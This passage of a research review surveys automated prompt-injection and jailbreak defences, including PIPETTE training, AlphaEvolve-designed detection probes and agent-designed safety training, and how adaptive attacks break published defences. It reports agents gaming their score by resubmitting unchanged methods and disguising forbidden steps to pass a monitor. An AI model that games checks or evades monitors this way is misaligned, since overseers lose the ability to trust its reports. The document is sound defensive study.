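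In most cases, the agent trained on PISmith's injections was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. Training on PISmith's injections still helped, because Zorz points out that the researchers chose the 40 pairs after simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

PIPETTE-Red's results also show that a large collection is not harmful in itself. PIPETTE-Red gathered more injections than either of the other generators (8,299 on Qwen3-4B and 2,112 on Llama-3.1-8B) and produced the strongest defence in all four settings. According to He and colleagues, its defence was stronger because its injections were more varied.

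### Measuring and rewarding variety

RL-Hammer and PISmith both include measures to encourage variety, but these work on wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy its diversity reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He and colleagues therefore compare strategies. A language model reads each successful injection and explains, without mentioning the particular task, how the text diverts the agent. The system turns each explanation into an embedding x and looks for a small set of basic strategies d₁, d₂, … that can be combined to reproduce the explanations:

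x ≈ γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …

For each explanation, the system chooses weights γ that make the approximation close but are mostly zero, so only a few basic strategies account for each injection. The full set of basic strategies is called a dictionary. When a new injection arrives, the system finds the basic strategies that best match it, and a language model rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain it. This rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the Explainability Score. A reworded version of an old trick should score close to 1, and a new trick close to 0.

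To test whether the generators kept discovering new strategies, He and colleagues built dictionaries from everything each generator had found by successive points in its training, and measured how well each dictionary explained one of the unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the first two of these training points. PIPETTE-Red's score reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama-3.1-8B.

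This supports the explanation that the extra injections were mostly repeats, but does not prove it. The score depends on two judgements by language models, and the generators also differ in how they sample injections. A more direct test would be to remove the repeats from PISmith's collection and retrain the agent.

PIPETTE-Red uses the score, which we can call E, as part of its reward:

variety reward = a × (1 − E)

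A successful injection with E = 0.9 earns a reward of 0.1, while one with E = 0.2 earns 0.8. A failed injection earns nothing, however original. The system rebuilds the dictionary at regular intervals, so a new trick soon stops counting as new. PIPETTE-Red relies on this reward to produce varied attacks, and its defender stays fixed until the attacks are complete. In Self-RedTeam, the variety comes from a defender that keeps learning.

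PIPETTE also changes how the defender learns. The reward u × (1 − a) is zero both when an agent obeys an injection and when it gives up on the user's task, so it does not tell the agent which mistake it made. He and colleagues add a reward for individual tokens. They calculate how likely the model would be to produce each token if a hint told it to ignore the injection, and how likely if a hint told it to obey:

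token reward = log(probability with "ignore" hint ÷ probability with "obey" hint)

If a token has a probability of 0.3 with the first hint and 0.1 with the second, the reward is log 3 ≈ 1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the reward is −1.1. The developer can provide these hints during training because the location of the injection is known, but the agent does not have them once it is in use. Training also rewards the agent for checking, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request.

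On Qwen3-4B, the complete method cut the average success rate of five static attacks on AgentDojo from 33.3% to 0.48%. The agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks rose from 61.9% to 65.0%, whereas most of the simpler training methods reduced its usefulness. The results below are for the stronger of the two adaptive searches, on the 40 selected pairs.

| Agent's model | Before training | Other trained defence | PIPETTE |
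|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | None tested | 10.0% |

OpenAI had already trained its open model GPT-OSS-20B to follow the instruction hierarchy, but the search still broke 37 of the 40 pairs before PIPETTE's training. It broke four afterwards. The search used a small model with 4 billion parameters to write its injections and had no instructions tailored to PIPETTE, so a stronger attacker who had studied the defence would probably break more.

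## Automated search for detectors and training methods

Machines produced the attacks used in the training projects above, but people devised the training methods. For example, He and colleagues worked out PIPETTE's token-by-token reward themselves. Two projects from 2026 also automated the design work. At Google DeepMind, a search program redesigned a probe, and at Anthropic, agents proposed their own ways of training a safer model.

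### What a probe computes

When a language model processes a request, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called the token's activations. A probe computes a single score for the request from the activations at one layer. Kramár and colleagues used a layer about halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash for their cyberattack probes.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. For one token with activations x₁, x₂, …, the score is

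s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The probe then has to combine the scores of all n tokens, a step known as pooling. The simplest way is to take the average:

request score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

If the request score is above a threshold, the system treats the request as an attack.

Averaging token scores works badly on long inputs. Suppose ten tokens in a 30-token request score 5 each, the other 20 score −1 each, and the threshold is 0. The average is (50 − 20)/30 = 1, so the probe flags the request. If the same ten tokens appear in a 10,000-token prompt where the rest is harmless code scoring −1 per token, the average is about −0.99 and the request passes.

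An attention probe takes a weighted average, using a second set of learned numbers to decide how much each token counts, but even this may not be enough. If each of the ten suspicious tokens counted 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the long prompt would still score about −0.45.

Kramár and colleagues designed two alternatives by hand. MultiMax uses several sets of weights, called heads. It takes the highest token score from each head and adds these up, so harmless text can't dilute a high score. But a longer harmless prompt is more likely to contain a token that scores high by accident. The rolling-means probe computes a weighted average for every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd token matters less.

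Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much, because the activations of prompts with up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the training hardware. So the researchers wanted a design that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

### The AlphaEvolve search

AlphaEvolve, the program-rewriting system, started from a short script that implemented a plain attention probe. For each rewrite, its language model received the best earlier versions as examples. The model could change the probe's structure and parts of its training, such as penalties on large weights. One run tested about 2,500 probes.

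The score, which the search tried to make as low as possible, was the largest of five weighted error rates.

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary prompts | 200 |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 40 |
| False alarms on harmless cybersecurity requests | 6.7 |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 4 |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 4 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as missing 5% of attacks. Jailbreaks were not part of the score.

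AlphaEvolve started from a script containing only the attention probe and arrived at MultiMax early in the run. Its version combined the heads using learned weights, whereas the hand-made version sums them. The more elaborate final version recorded both the lowest and highest values of each feature in the prompt, and used a gate, another set of learned weights, to amplify or suppress features. Some late versions contained comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues think this happened because one of their instructions to the language model was to come up with a crazy idea.

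### Evolved and hand-designed probes

The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest error on validation data, and tested it on separate data. The overall error below is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary prompts counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The other columns show individual error rates.

| Detector | Overall error | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed known jailbreaks | Missed rewritten attacks |
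|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 6.18% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe (start of the search) | 3.53% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Rolling-means probe | 2.64% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Evolved probe, early | 2.87% | 1.1% | 7.8% | 42.3% | 28.1% |
| Evolved probe, final | 2.53% | 1.7% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 2.04% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

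The search corrected the starting probe's main weakness, which was missing attacks in long prompts. The attention probe missed 88% of these attacks and the final evolved probe missed 5%, although both probes learned their weights from short prompts. AlphaEvolve received scores on some long prompts during the search, so the test was not completely independent. But the human designers were also working on long inputs and presumably learned from similar results.

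The final evolved probe performed about as well as the best hand-designed one, the rolling-means probe. When Kramár and colleagues simulated repeating the training and selection many times, the rolling-means probe beat the evolved probe in 51% of cases. Both usually beat the attention probe.

During the search, AlphaEvolve closed about half of the gap between the attention probe it started from and a perfect probe. In the final comparison, the error fell by only 28%, from 3.53% to 2.53%. Kramár and colleagues believe that some of the early progress came from lucky starting points, which can look like better designs during a search.

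The probe AlphaEvolve found worked well on long inputs but was not better for every purpose. Its advantage also depended on how heavily missed attacks were weighted. When the researchers gave them a fifth of the weight, the evolved probe's overall error was 0.96% and the attention probe's was 0.94%. The two also performed almost identically on unrelated tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, where the test inputs resembled the training data.

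All the probes cost about the same to run, less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to check each request. One combined detector used a probe for the clear cases and sent about 8% of requests to Flash. It had a lower error than either had alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

The evolved probes did worst on the kinds of attack that the search had ignored. The starting probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, while the early evolved version missed 42.3% and the final one 11.3%, most likely because getting worse at jailbreaks did not affect a candidate's score. The final probe also missed 32% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 13.5% for Flash. The training data included only 41 such conversations.

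The last column of the table comes from a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack as part of a story. The final evolved probe did much better here than the hand-designed one but still missed more than a quarter of the attacks. Gemini rewrote each attack only once because, in an earlier version, ten rounds of feedback worked no better than ten independent first attempts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that none of their techniques greatly reduces the success of adaptive attacks.

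They also used AlphaEvolve to improve the attacker's instructions for rewriting attacks, which raised the success rate from 20% to 26%. In early runs, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced jailbreaks so long that they crashed the servers, because the score counted a missing reply as a success. The researchers changed the score to count missing replies as failures.

### Agents that propose training methods

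A probe is a small program with a narrow job. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave a search much more freedom by letting agents decide how to train a whole model. Anthropic had already tried related ideas. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), an agent used further training to reduce sycophancy, political bias and one family of jailbreaks.

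Chen and colleagues studied ten kinds of failure. Only jailbreaks and prompt injection involve an attack on the model. The other eight are sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), deception, hallucination, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) and concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to improve a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters). In each round, an agent read a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, then chose a method. Each method was a complete training program, so the agent could decide both the training objective and the data.

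Before running the program, the agent wrote a short paper describing the method and why it might work. One monitor, also a language model, rejected programs that used test data or copied the outputs of a stronger model. A second monitor rejected papers that did not match the code. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate evaluator returned the scores. Across all ten failures, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

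### Scoring the fixes

Each failure had between three and five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. The evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score of 1 the training had covered:

gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

It then combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method could not easily win by specialising in one kind of attack. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%. A method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero.

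The agents knew which benchmarks counted but never saw the test questions. Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, and the agents did not know which one it was or what it contained. The table shows the tests and the best results for the two kinds of attack.

| | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Phi-4-mini | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Benchmarks in the score | HarmBench and two sets of attacks from JailbreakBench | Open-Prompt-Injection and two tests from Tensor Trust |
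| Held-out benchmark | StrongREJECT | InjecAgent, which tests agents with tools |
| Gap closed by the best method | 67% | 79% |

For all ten failures, the highest-ranked method also improved results on the held-out benchmark. The researchers then used the held-out results to choose one of the leading methods for each failure and test it further. The chosen methods still worked on larger models, which were about twice the size of the original for the two kinds of attack and up to 4.7 times its size for other failures.

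The strongest evidence comes from Petri, an automated audit in which one language model invents new scenarios and another rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 to 10. Petri was not used to choose the methods. On prompt injection, the average rating after three turns was 8.7 for the untrained model and 2.1 for the trained one.

Chen and colleagues ran another team of agents that tried to improve scores only on Open-Prompt-Injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap there and 69.4% on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark. But it closed only 2.0% on one Tensor Trust test and made the model worse on the other. A model can therefore do well on InjecAgent and still be vulnerable to other injections.

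The effect on usefulness is uncertain too. The evaluator rejected a method only if it clearly reduced the model's performance in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to count as clear. For both kinds of attack, the chosen method passed despite reducing the instruction-following score by about 10 to 12 points.

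Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, could change only the training data. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap with around 2,400 examples, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. This comparison favours Sonnet 5, because it was optimising for the same kind of Petri audit used for the final score, whereas Anthropic's normal training has many other aims.

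### The comparison with human researchers

To see how people would approach the same problems, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The participants had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea. Chen's team then implemented each idea and tested it with the same evaluator.

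The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The differences were large on the two kinds of attack, where no human idea closed more than 10% of the gap on jailbreaks or 15% on prompt injection.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Each human idea was a first attempt, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the winner look better than it is. A fairer test would let people run experiments with the same amount of computing, although they would probably run far fewer.

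According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 85% is an average of the best methods from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. The best human idea closed 68%.

The agents got similar results whether they began with a human proposal (30 runs) or chose their own direction (another 30 runs). On jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas made their early proposals more varied, but within about 20 methods they had settled on much the same approach as the other teams.

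### Attempts to game the score

After each run, a monitor checked the agents' reasoning and actions for signs of cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the suspicious cases and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%).

In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. One agent called this "just a lottery" in its reasoning. In ten cases, an agent built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent disguised a forbidden step so that the reviewer would approve it. Some of the 39 attempts fell into more than one category. Only one reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None was among the methods that the researchers reported.

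The true number could be higher, since the monitor could count only the cases it detected. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning. The company warns that later models may not.

### How much was new

Some improvements only adjust a known design, for example by changing a threshold or the number of heads in a probe. AlphaEvolve changed how the probe works by replacing a weighted average with a maximum, but that idea was already well established in text classification and was very probably in the language model's training data. The final version's combination of gates with the highest and lowest values may be original as a whole, but it worked no better overall than a simpler design made by hand.

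Anthropic's agents also mostly recombined published methods. Of their proposals for reducing sycophancy, 98% were to train the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on work from 2023. To defend against jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with edits to the "refusal direction", a pattern in a model's activations that researchers had already linked to refusals.

The best method for reducing deception is a good example of what the agents added. It trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives to a neutral question. The best human proposal did this too, and also used the model's own answers as training data. The agents added a clever way to build data for this known kind of training. They used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so the model had to respond to the truth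 of the statement and could not simply learn to contradict anything in the prompt.

Chen and colleagues asked several language models to compare the ideas with the literature and rate how unusual and how surprising they were from 1 to 100. The averages for human ideas, typical agent ideas and the agents' winning ideas all fell between 33 and 45. On their scale, this is near the boundary between minor variants of published methods and ideas with a substantial new element. By this measure, neither the people nor the agents produced much that was radically new.

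The agents could produce more unusual methods when the researchers required it. In two further runs, a judge rejected every proposal it rated 60 or lower for surprise. The winning method's rating rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Some of this increase may come from proposals worded to satisfy the judge, since the agents could resubmit without limit. In the Petri audit, the more unusual method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

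People still decided what both searches should achieve and how to measure it. For the probe, they also provided the starting script and the training data, including attacks labelled by cybersecurity experts. Kramár and colleagues describe repeatedly running a small search, finding out why results on other tests lagged behind the score, and fixing the setup before trying a larger search.

Anthropic's agents did more of the work themselves, building their own training data from templates, public datasets and the target model's answers. But people chose the ten failures and checked every benchmark by reading about 25 of its questions and 25 of the model's responses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method only works for failures people can already measure, because the agents need a benchmark to optimise against.

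## How machine-designed defences fare against attacks they were not built on

Every search described so far depended on particular tests or a particular opponent. A defence that does well against these may still fail against other attacks, and researchers then call it brittle. Brittleness can come from the attacks, model or benchmark used in the search, or from luck. A test that exposes one of these causes can miss the others.

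### Fitting the attacks

An automated search for defences keeps whatever stops the attacks in its collection. If every planted email in that collection greets an AI assistant before making its request, a filter that deletes such greetings would score perfectly. But it would miss an email from a florist that hides a request for a tulip poem in what looks like an order form.

When Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo in 2024, they warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any specific attack without being robust. They intended others to add adaptive attacks to the framework, but many researchers have reported results on its built-in attack, a hand-written template.

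A fixed collection of attacks also stops being useful for training after a few rounds. *CoDeL* (2026) describes a system that alternates between improving injections and improving an agent's defence. When the attacker was limited to AgentDojo's original attacks, the attack success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and then gradually to zero. When the attacker kept improving, the rate fell more slowly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. The fixed attacks were an easier test, so the lower final rate does not show that the defence was stronger.

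Testing on unseen tasks exposes only part of this problem. It showed that most of the 97 patterns in one of HARD's gates described attacks HARD had already encountered. But if the unseen tasks carry the same kind of attack as the old ones, a defence that relies on a feature common to those attacks will still pass. To detect that reliance, testers need to use a different method of attack.

### Fitting one model or benchmark

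How well a defensive prompt works depends on the model that reads it. The final AEGIS prompt, for example, caught nearly all injected essays with one model and few with another. Code in a harness depends less on the model, and the harness from Evolution Under Fire worked on a second model without further search. Li and colleagues accept that defences depend on the model and run EvoSafeHarness separately for each model and setting.

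How well a hand-made defence works can also depend on the model. One such defence, Progent, limits an agent's tool calls to a policy derived from the user's request. When Wang and colleagues reproduced it for comparison with Evolution Under Fire, 66 of 560 attacks succeeded on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 282 without a defence. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, 510 succeeded, compared with 180 without a defence. This near-tripling may be due to a fault in the reproduction, so it is weak evidence against Progent itself. It does show that a defence's results on one model are a poor guide to its results on another.

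The choice of benchmark can matter as much. In tests by Ma, Li and colleagues (*AutoDojo*, 2026), Progent hardly affected ordinary work on AgentDojo, where GPT-4o-mini completed 63.2% of tasks with it and 66.7% without it. On AgentDyn, the model completed 6.7% with Progent and 46.7% without it. AgentDyn's tasks include legitimate outside instructions, which a policy based only on the user's request can't anticipate.

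### Luck in selection

Even with a perfectly varied collection of attacks, the best candidate in a search usually looks better than it is. Consider a hypothetical search that produces 100 equally good candidates, each with a true attack success rate of 5%. The search scores each of them on 500 independent cases, so the expected number of successful attacks is 500 × 0.05 = 25. The actual counts vary by chance, with a standard deviation of

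√(500 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.9

Any one candidate has about a 1% chance of letting through 14 or fewer attacks. With 100 candidates, the chance that at least one does so is about two in three. The best candidate will typically let through about 14 attacks, or 2.8%, so the search will appear to have nearly halved the attack success rate. On 500 fresh cases, the same candidate will let through about 25 attacks, because it was never better than the others.

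The size of the illusion depends on how many candidates the search tries and how many cases it uses to score them.

| Candidates, all with a true rate of 5% | Cases per candidate | Typical best score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0% |
| 100 | 500 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 2,000 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2.2% |

With 50 cases, about eight of the 100 candidates would stop every attack by chance alone.

In practice, candidates differ in quality, so a low score partly reflects a better defence, and the lead shrinks less on fresh cases. The effect is also weaker when the candidates are small variations on one another and face the same cases, because their scores then rise and fall together. It is stronger when the cases resemble each other. AgentDyn's 560 attack cases combine 60 user tasks with 28 attacker goals, and each goal appears in 20 cases, so a candidate that happens to resist one goal can improve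 its result on 20 cases at once. Rescoring the same candidate until it gets a good result also strengthens the effect, and some of Anthropic's agents resubmitted unchanged methods, evidently for this purpose.

The same calculation applies to Evolution Under Fire, which has no separate test set. Its final harness allowed 17 of 560 attacks, or 3.0%. Among 100 candidates with a true rate of 5%, the best would typically allow about 16, so the harness's true rate on attacks of this kind might be about 5%. But luck on this scale cannot explain a fall from 282 successful attacks to 17. If the improvement is misleading, a more likely reason is that the harness was fitted to these particular attacks.

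Small samples can also make it look as if attackers and defenders are responding to each other. In *Peer Pressure* (2026), a study of evolving attackers and defenders in code security, the attacker's evasion rate over six successive periods was 50%, 25%, 75%, 67%, 50% and 0%. Each period contained only two to four relevant rounds, so an attacker with a constant evasion rate of 45% could easily produce the same range, even though the sequence looks like an arms race that the defender finally wins. The final 0% was 0 of 3 rounds, a result such an attacker would get 17% of the time (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). The paper therefore does not claim that the defender won.

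A search can select a candidate that scored well partly by luck. To correct for this, researchers can keep a final test set out of the search and score only the chosen candidate on it, as the Google DeepMind researchers did with their probes. If researchers change the design after seeing the final result and test again, the test set becomes part of the search, and its scores will start to overstate how well the chosen candidate works.

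### Stronger attacks on 12 published defences

Testing a defence on separate examples from the same collection does not show how well it would withstand someone trying to break it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences, assuming that an attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. For each defence, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to succeed, using gradients, reinforcement learning, search with a language model or human testers.

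The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The Meta SecAlign paper, for example, reported 2% on AgentDojo, and Zhou, Li and Wang reported at most 6% for RPO, their optimised defensive text. The table shows the success rates that Nasr and colleagues achieved with automated adaptive attacks. Most of the agent tests used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Kind of defence | How its developers made it | Adaptive attack success |
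|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt | By hand | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | By hand | 95% |
| RPO | Prompt | Optimised with gradients | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Learned | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Learned | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | Learned | 96% |
| Protect AI | Detector | Learned | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | Learned | 94% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Learned | 71% |
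| Model Armor | Detector | Not public | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Learned | Over 80% |
| MELON | Hidden check | By hand | 89% |

The two hidden checks rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while it reads suspicious text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. MELON runs the agent again with a different request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls, which would suggest that planted text caused them. Keeping MELON secret gave only modest protection. On Llama-3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and in 95% when the attacker had full knowledge of it. The figure for Data Sentinel instead measures how accurately the hijacked model performed the attacker's task.

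The three hand-made defences also failed, so machine design does not explain these failures. They let through 89% to 99% of attacks, and the eight learned or optimised defences let through 71% to 100%. Nasr and colleagues caution that rates for different defences are not always comparable, so the table doesn't show that either approach is better. The table contains no defence written by a language model. RPO is the nearest equivalent to the machine-written prompts and rules described earlier, because a search chose its wording, and it did about as badly as the two prompts written by hand.

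The protected model also affected the results. On GPT-5 Mini, AgentDojo's static attack never succeeded, with or without a defence, so it could not show whether a defence helped. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases without a defence, 47% with Spotlighting, 49% with PIGuard and 81% with Protect AI. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness, but the Spotlighting result on this model suggests some benefit. They expect a larger budget would raise all these rates.

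Over 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of defence, model and task. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 attempts each. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each combination and the search had a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two had lower rates than the search.

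For a company that deploys an agent, though, the collective figure may be the relevant one. In a Spotlighting challenge with GPT-5 Mini, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded, but at least one attacker still got through.

### AutoDojo: injections fitted to each defence

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence can be broken at all, so they gave the attacker every advantage. Ma and colleagues tested a weaker attacker that many companies could plausibly face. Their benchmark, AutoDojo, generates injections for a particular agent and defence. The attacker does not know which defence is in place and sees only how often each injection succeeded. It has a language model use these success rates to revise the injections over just six rounds.

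Ma and colleagues tested ten defences on five models. These are some of their results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Static attack | AutoDojo | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
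| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

Some AutoDojo rates are lower than the static rates because Ma and colleagues counted only newly written injections. A real attacker could use whichever kind of injection worked better, so the higher rate is a fairer measure of the risk.

The adapted attacks did the most damage to PIGuard, Protect AI and DataFilter, which remove suspicious passages before the agent reads them. These defences look for text that resembles an instruction, and AutoDojo found injections that read like ordinary data. In one case, PIGuard let through a bill with altered payment details, and the agent paid the attacker.

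Progent, DRIFT, ROPE and CaMeL, which limit what the agent may do, held up better. ROPE checks where an account number came from, for instance, and rewording an injection does not change that. CaMeL applies similar checks, but with it the agent could complete only 26.3% of ordinary tasks. Ma and some of the same colleagues also developed ROPE, so it would be useful for an independent group to repeat the comparison.

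This suggests that what a defence checks matters more than whether a person or a machine designed it. The harnesses that EvoSafeHarness produced all compare proposed actions with the user's request, so they might share some of this resistance. HARD's gate compares tool calls with a list of known patterns, so it seems more vulnerable to reworded attacks. AutoDojo tested neither defence, so these are predictions.

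AutoDojo's attacks also succeeded more often when users left more of the decision to outside content. When the user asked for a specific action and supplied all the details, 17.3% of attacks got past PIGuard and succeeded on GPT-4o-mini. When the user told the agent to follow whatever instructions a page or list contained, 54.2% succeeded, though there were only 24 such cases. A defence may therefore look stronger on precise requests than it would with real users, who often delegate the details.

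The gap between static and adapted attacks was much smaller on some other models. With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo's attack success rate was 5.1% on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. But on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model, it was still 8.2%, compared with zero for the static attack.

PIGuard let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's attacks and 71% of those in the tests by Nasr and colleagues. The two sets of tests used different models, tasks and attackers. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts and gave the attacker the detector's scores. But more information does not always help the attacker. When Ma and colleagues gave AutoDojo PIGuard's internal scores and the reasons for each failure, its success rate fell from 28.0% to 23.4%, largely because it focused on getting injections past the detector and they became worse at persuading the agent.

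Access to a defence's code can still help attackers. According to the abstract of *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants that read the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and DRIFT produced attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%. Automated search has also produced stronger attack algorithms, and *Claudini* (2026) argues that any new defence should at least be tested against such search.

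### Static and adaptive results side by side

RPO is the only machine-designed defence in this report that Nasr and colleagues or Ma and colleagues tested. For most of the others, the best available evidence is the adaptive tests that their own developers ran. The table shows the results of these tests. Arrows show the change from the undefended or original system to the defended one, and single figures are for the defended system. For the Gemini probe, the figures are the shares of attacks missed before and after the search.

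| System | Static attacks | Adaptive or newly generated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | 0–6% | 98% |
| SED | 49.0% → 0.42% | 98.0% → 17.8%; 50.0% → 7.8% |
| HARD | 66.3% → 12.1% | 36.1% → 26.5%; 30.9% → 12.1% |
| Evolution Under Fire | 50.4% → 3.0% | 70.7% → 18.3% |
| CoDeL | 40.4% → 0.0% | 29.4% → 3.2% |
| Self-RedTeam | 74.2% → 37.2% | 21.8% → 10.8%; 76% → 66% |
| PIPETTE | 33.3% → 0.48% | 17.5% → 2.5%; 70.0% → 5.0%; 92.5% → 10.0% |
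| Gemini probe | 2.4% → 11.3% | 43.4% → 27.6% |

The two columns often come from different attacks, benchmarks or models, so the difference between them measures brittleness only roughly. For example, SED's static figure is for prompt injection, while its adaptive figures are for jailbreaks. HARD allows a closer comparison, because all its figures in the table concern harmful requests typed by the user. Of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, HARD prevented about 82% of the static ones, but only about 27% of those from the attacker that rewrote its requests.

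Attacks that adapt can also be weak. HARD's rewriting attacker succeeded in only 36.1% of cases with no defence in place, and PAIR succeeded against the original model behind Self-RedTeam in only 21.8%. These attackers probably missed weaknesses that a better one could find. PIPETTE's test on GPT-OSS-20B is more informative because the attack nearly always succeeded before training.

### Whether a learning defence escapes the problem

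Developers of self-improving defences answer results like those of Nasr and colleagues by arguing that a defence that learns from its own failures would not stay broken for long. Ruan and colleagues, who built HARD, argue that attackers keep changing their methods, so any fixed defence will eventually fail, and repairing it by hand is slow and costly. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (2026) describes the ideal as a continuing process in which new attacks expose new weaknesses and each improvement in the defence changes what the next attack has to overcome.

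Some evidence suggests that defences work better when they are continually updated against new attacks. In *CoDeL*, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2% when only the attacker could improve, and fell to 3.2% when both sides could. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier research on image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks soon failed. The only adversarial training that gave meaningful robustness generated new attacks against the current model throughout training, and it protected only against the kinds of attack used.

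However, a learning defence is still fixed between updates. Ma and colleagues point out that a developer can retrain a detector on AutoDojo's injections, but an attacker can then run AutoDojo again on the new version. Suppose a florist finds wording that gets past SED's current rules and sends it to 1,000 assistants within a minute. SED may learn from the first tulip poem, but by then the other 999 assistants have probably written theirs. The delay would matter more if the injection requested a bank transfer instead of a harmless poem, because the transfer may be impossible to reverse.

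Attackers could also do much of their work in private on a copy of a similar agent, where the defender cannot learn from their failures. Wang and colleagues replayed the 82 attacks their search had generated against four other harnesses. Forty-three succeeded against all four, and 36 did so while still letting the agent finish the user's task. If the harnesses were closely related, this overstates how well attacks carry over between unrelated defences.

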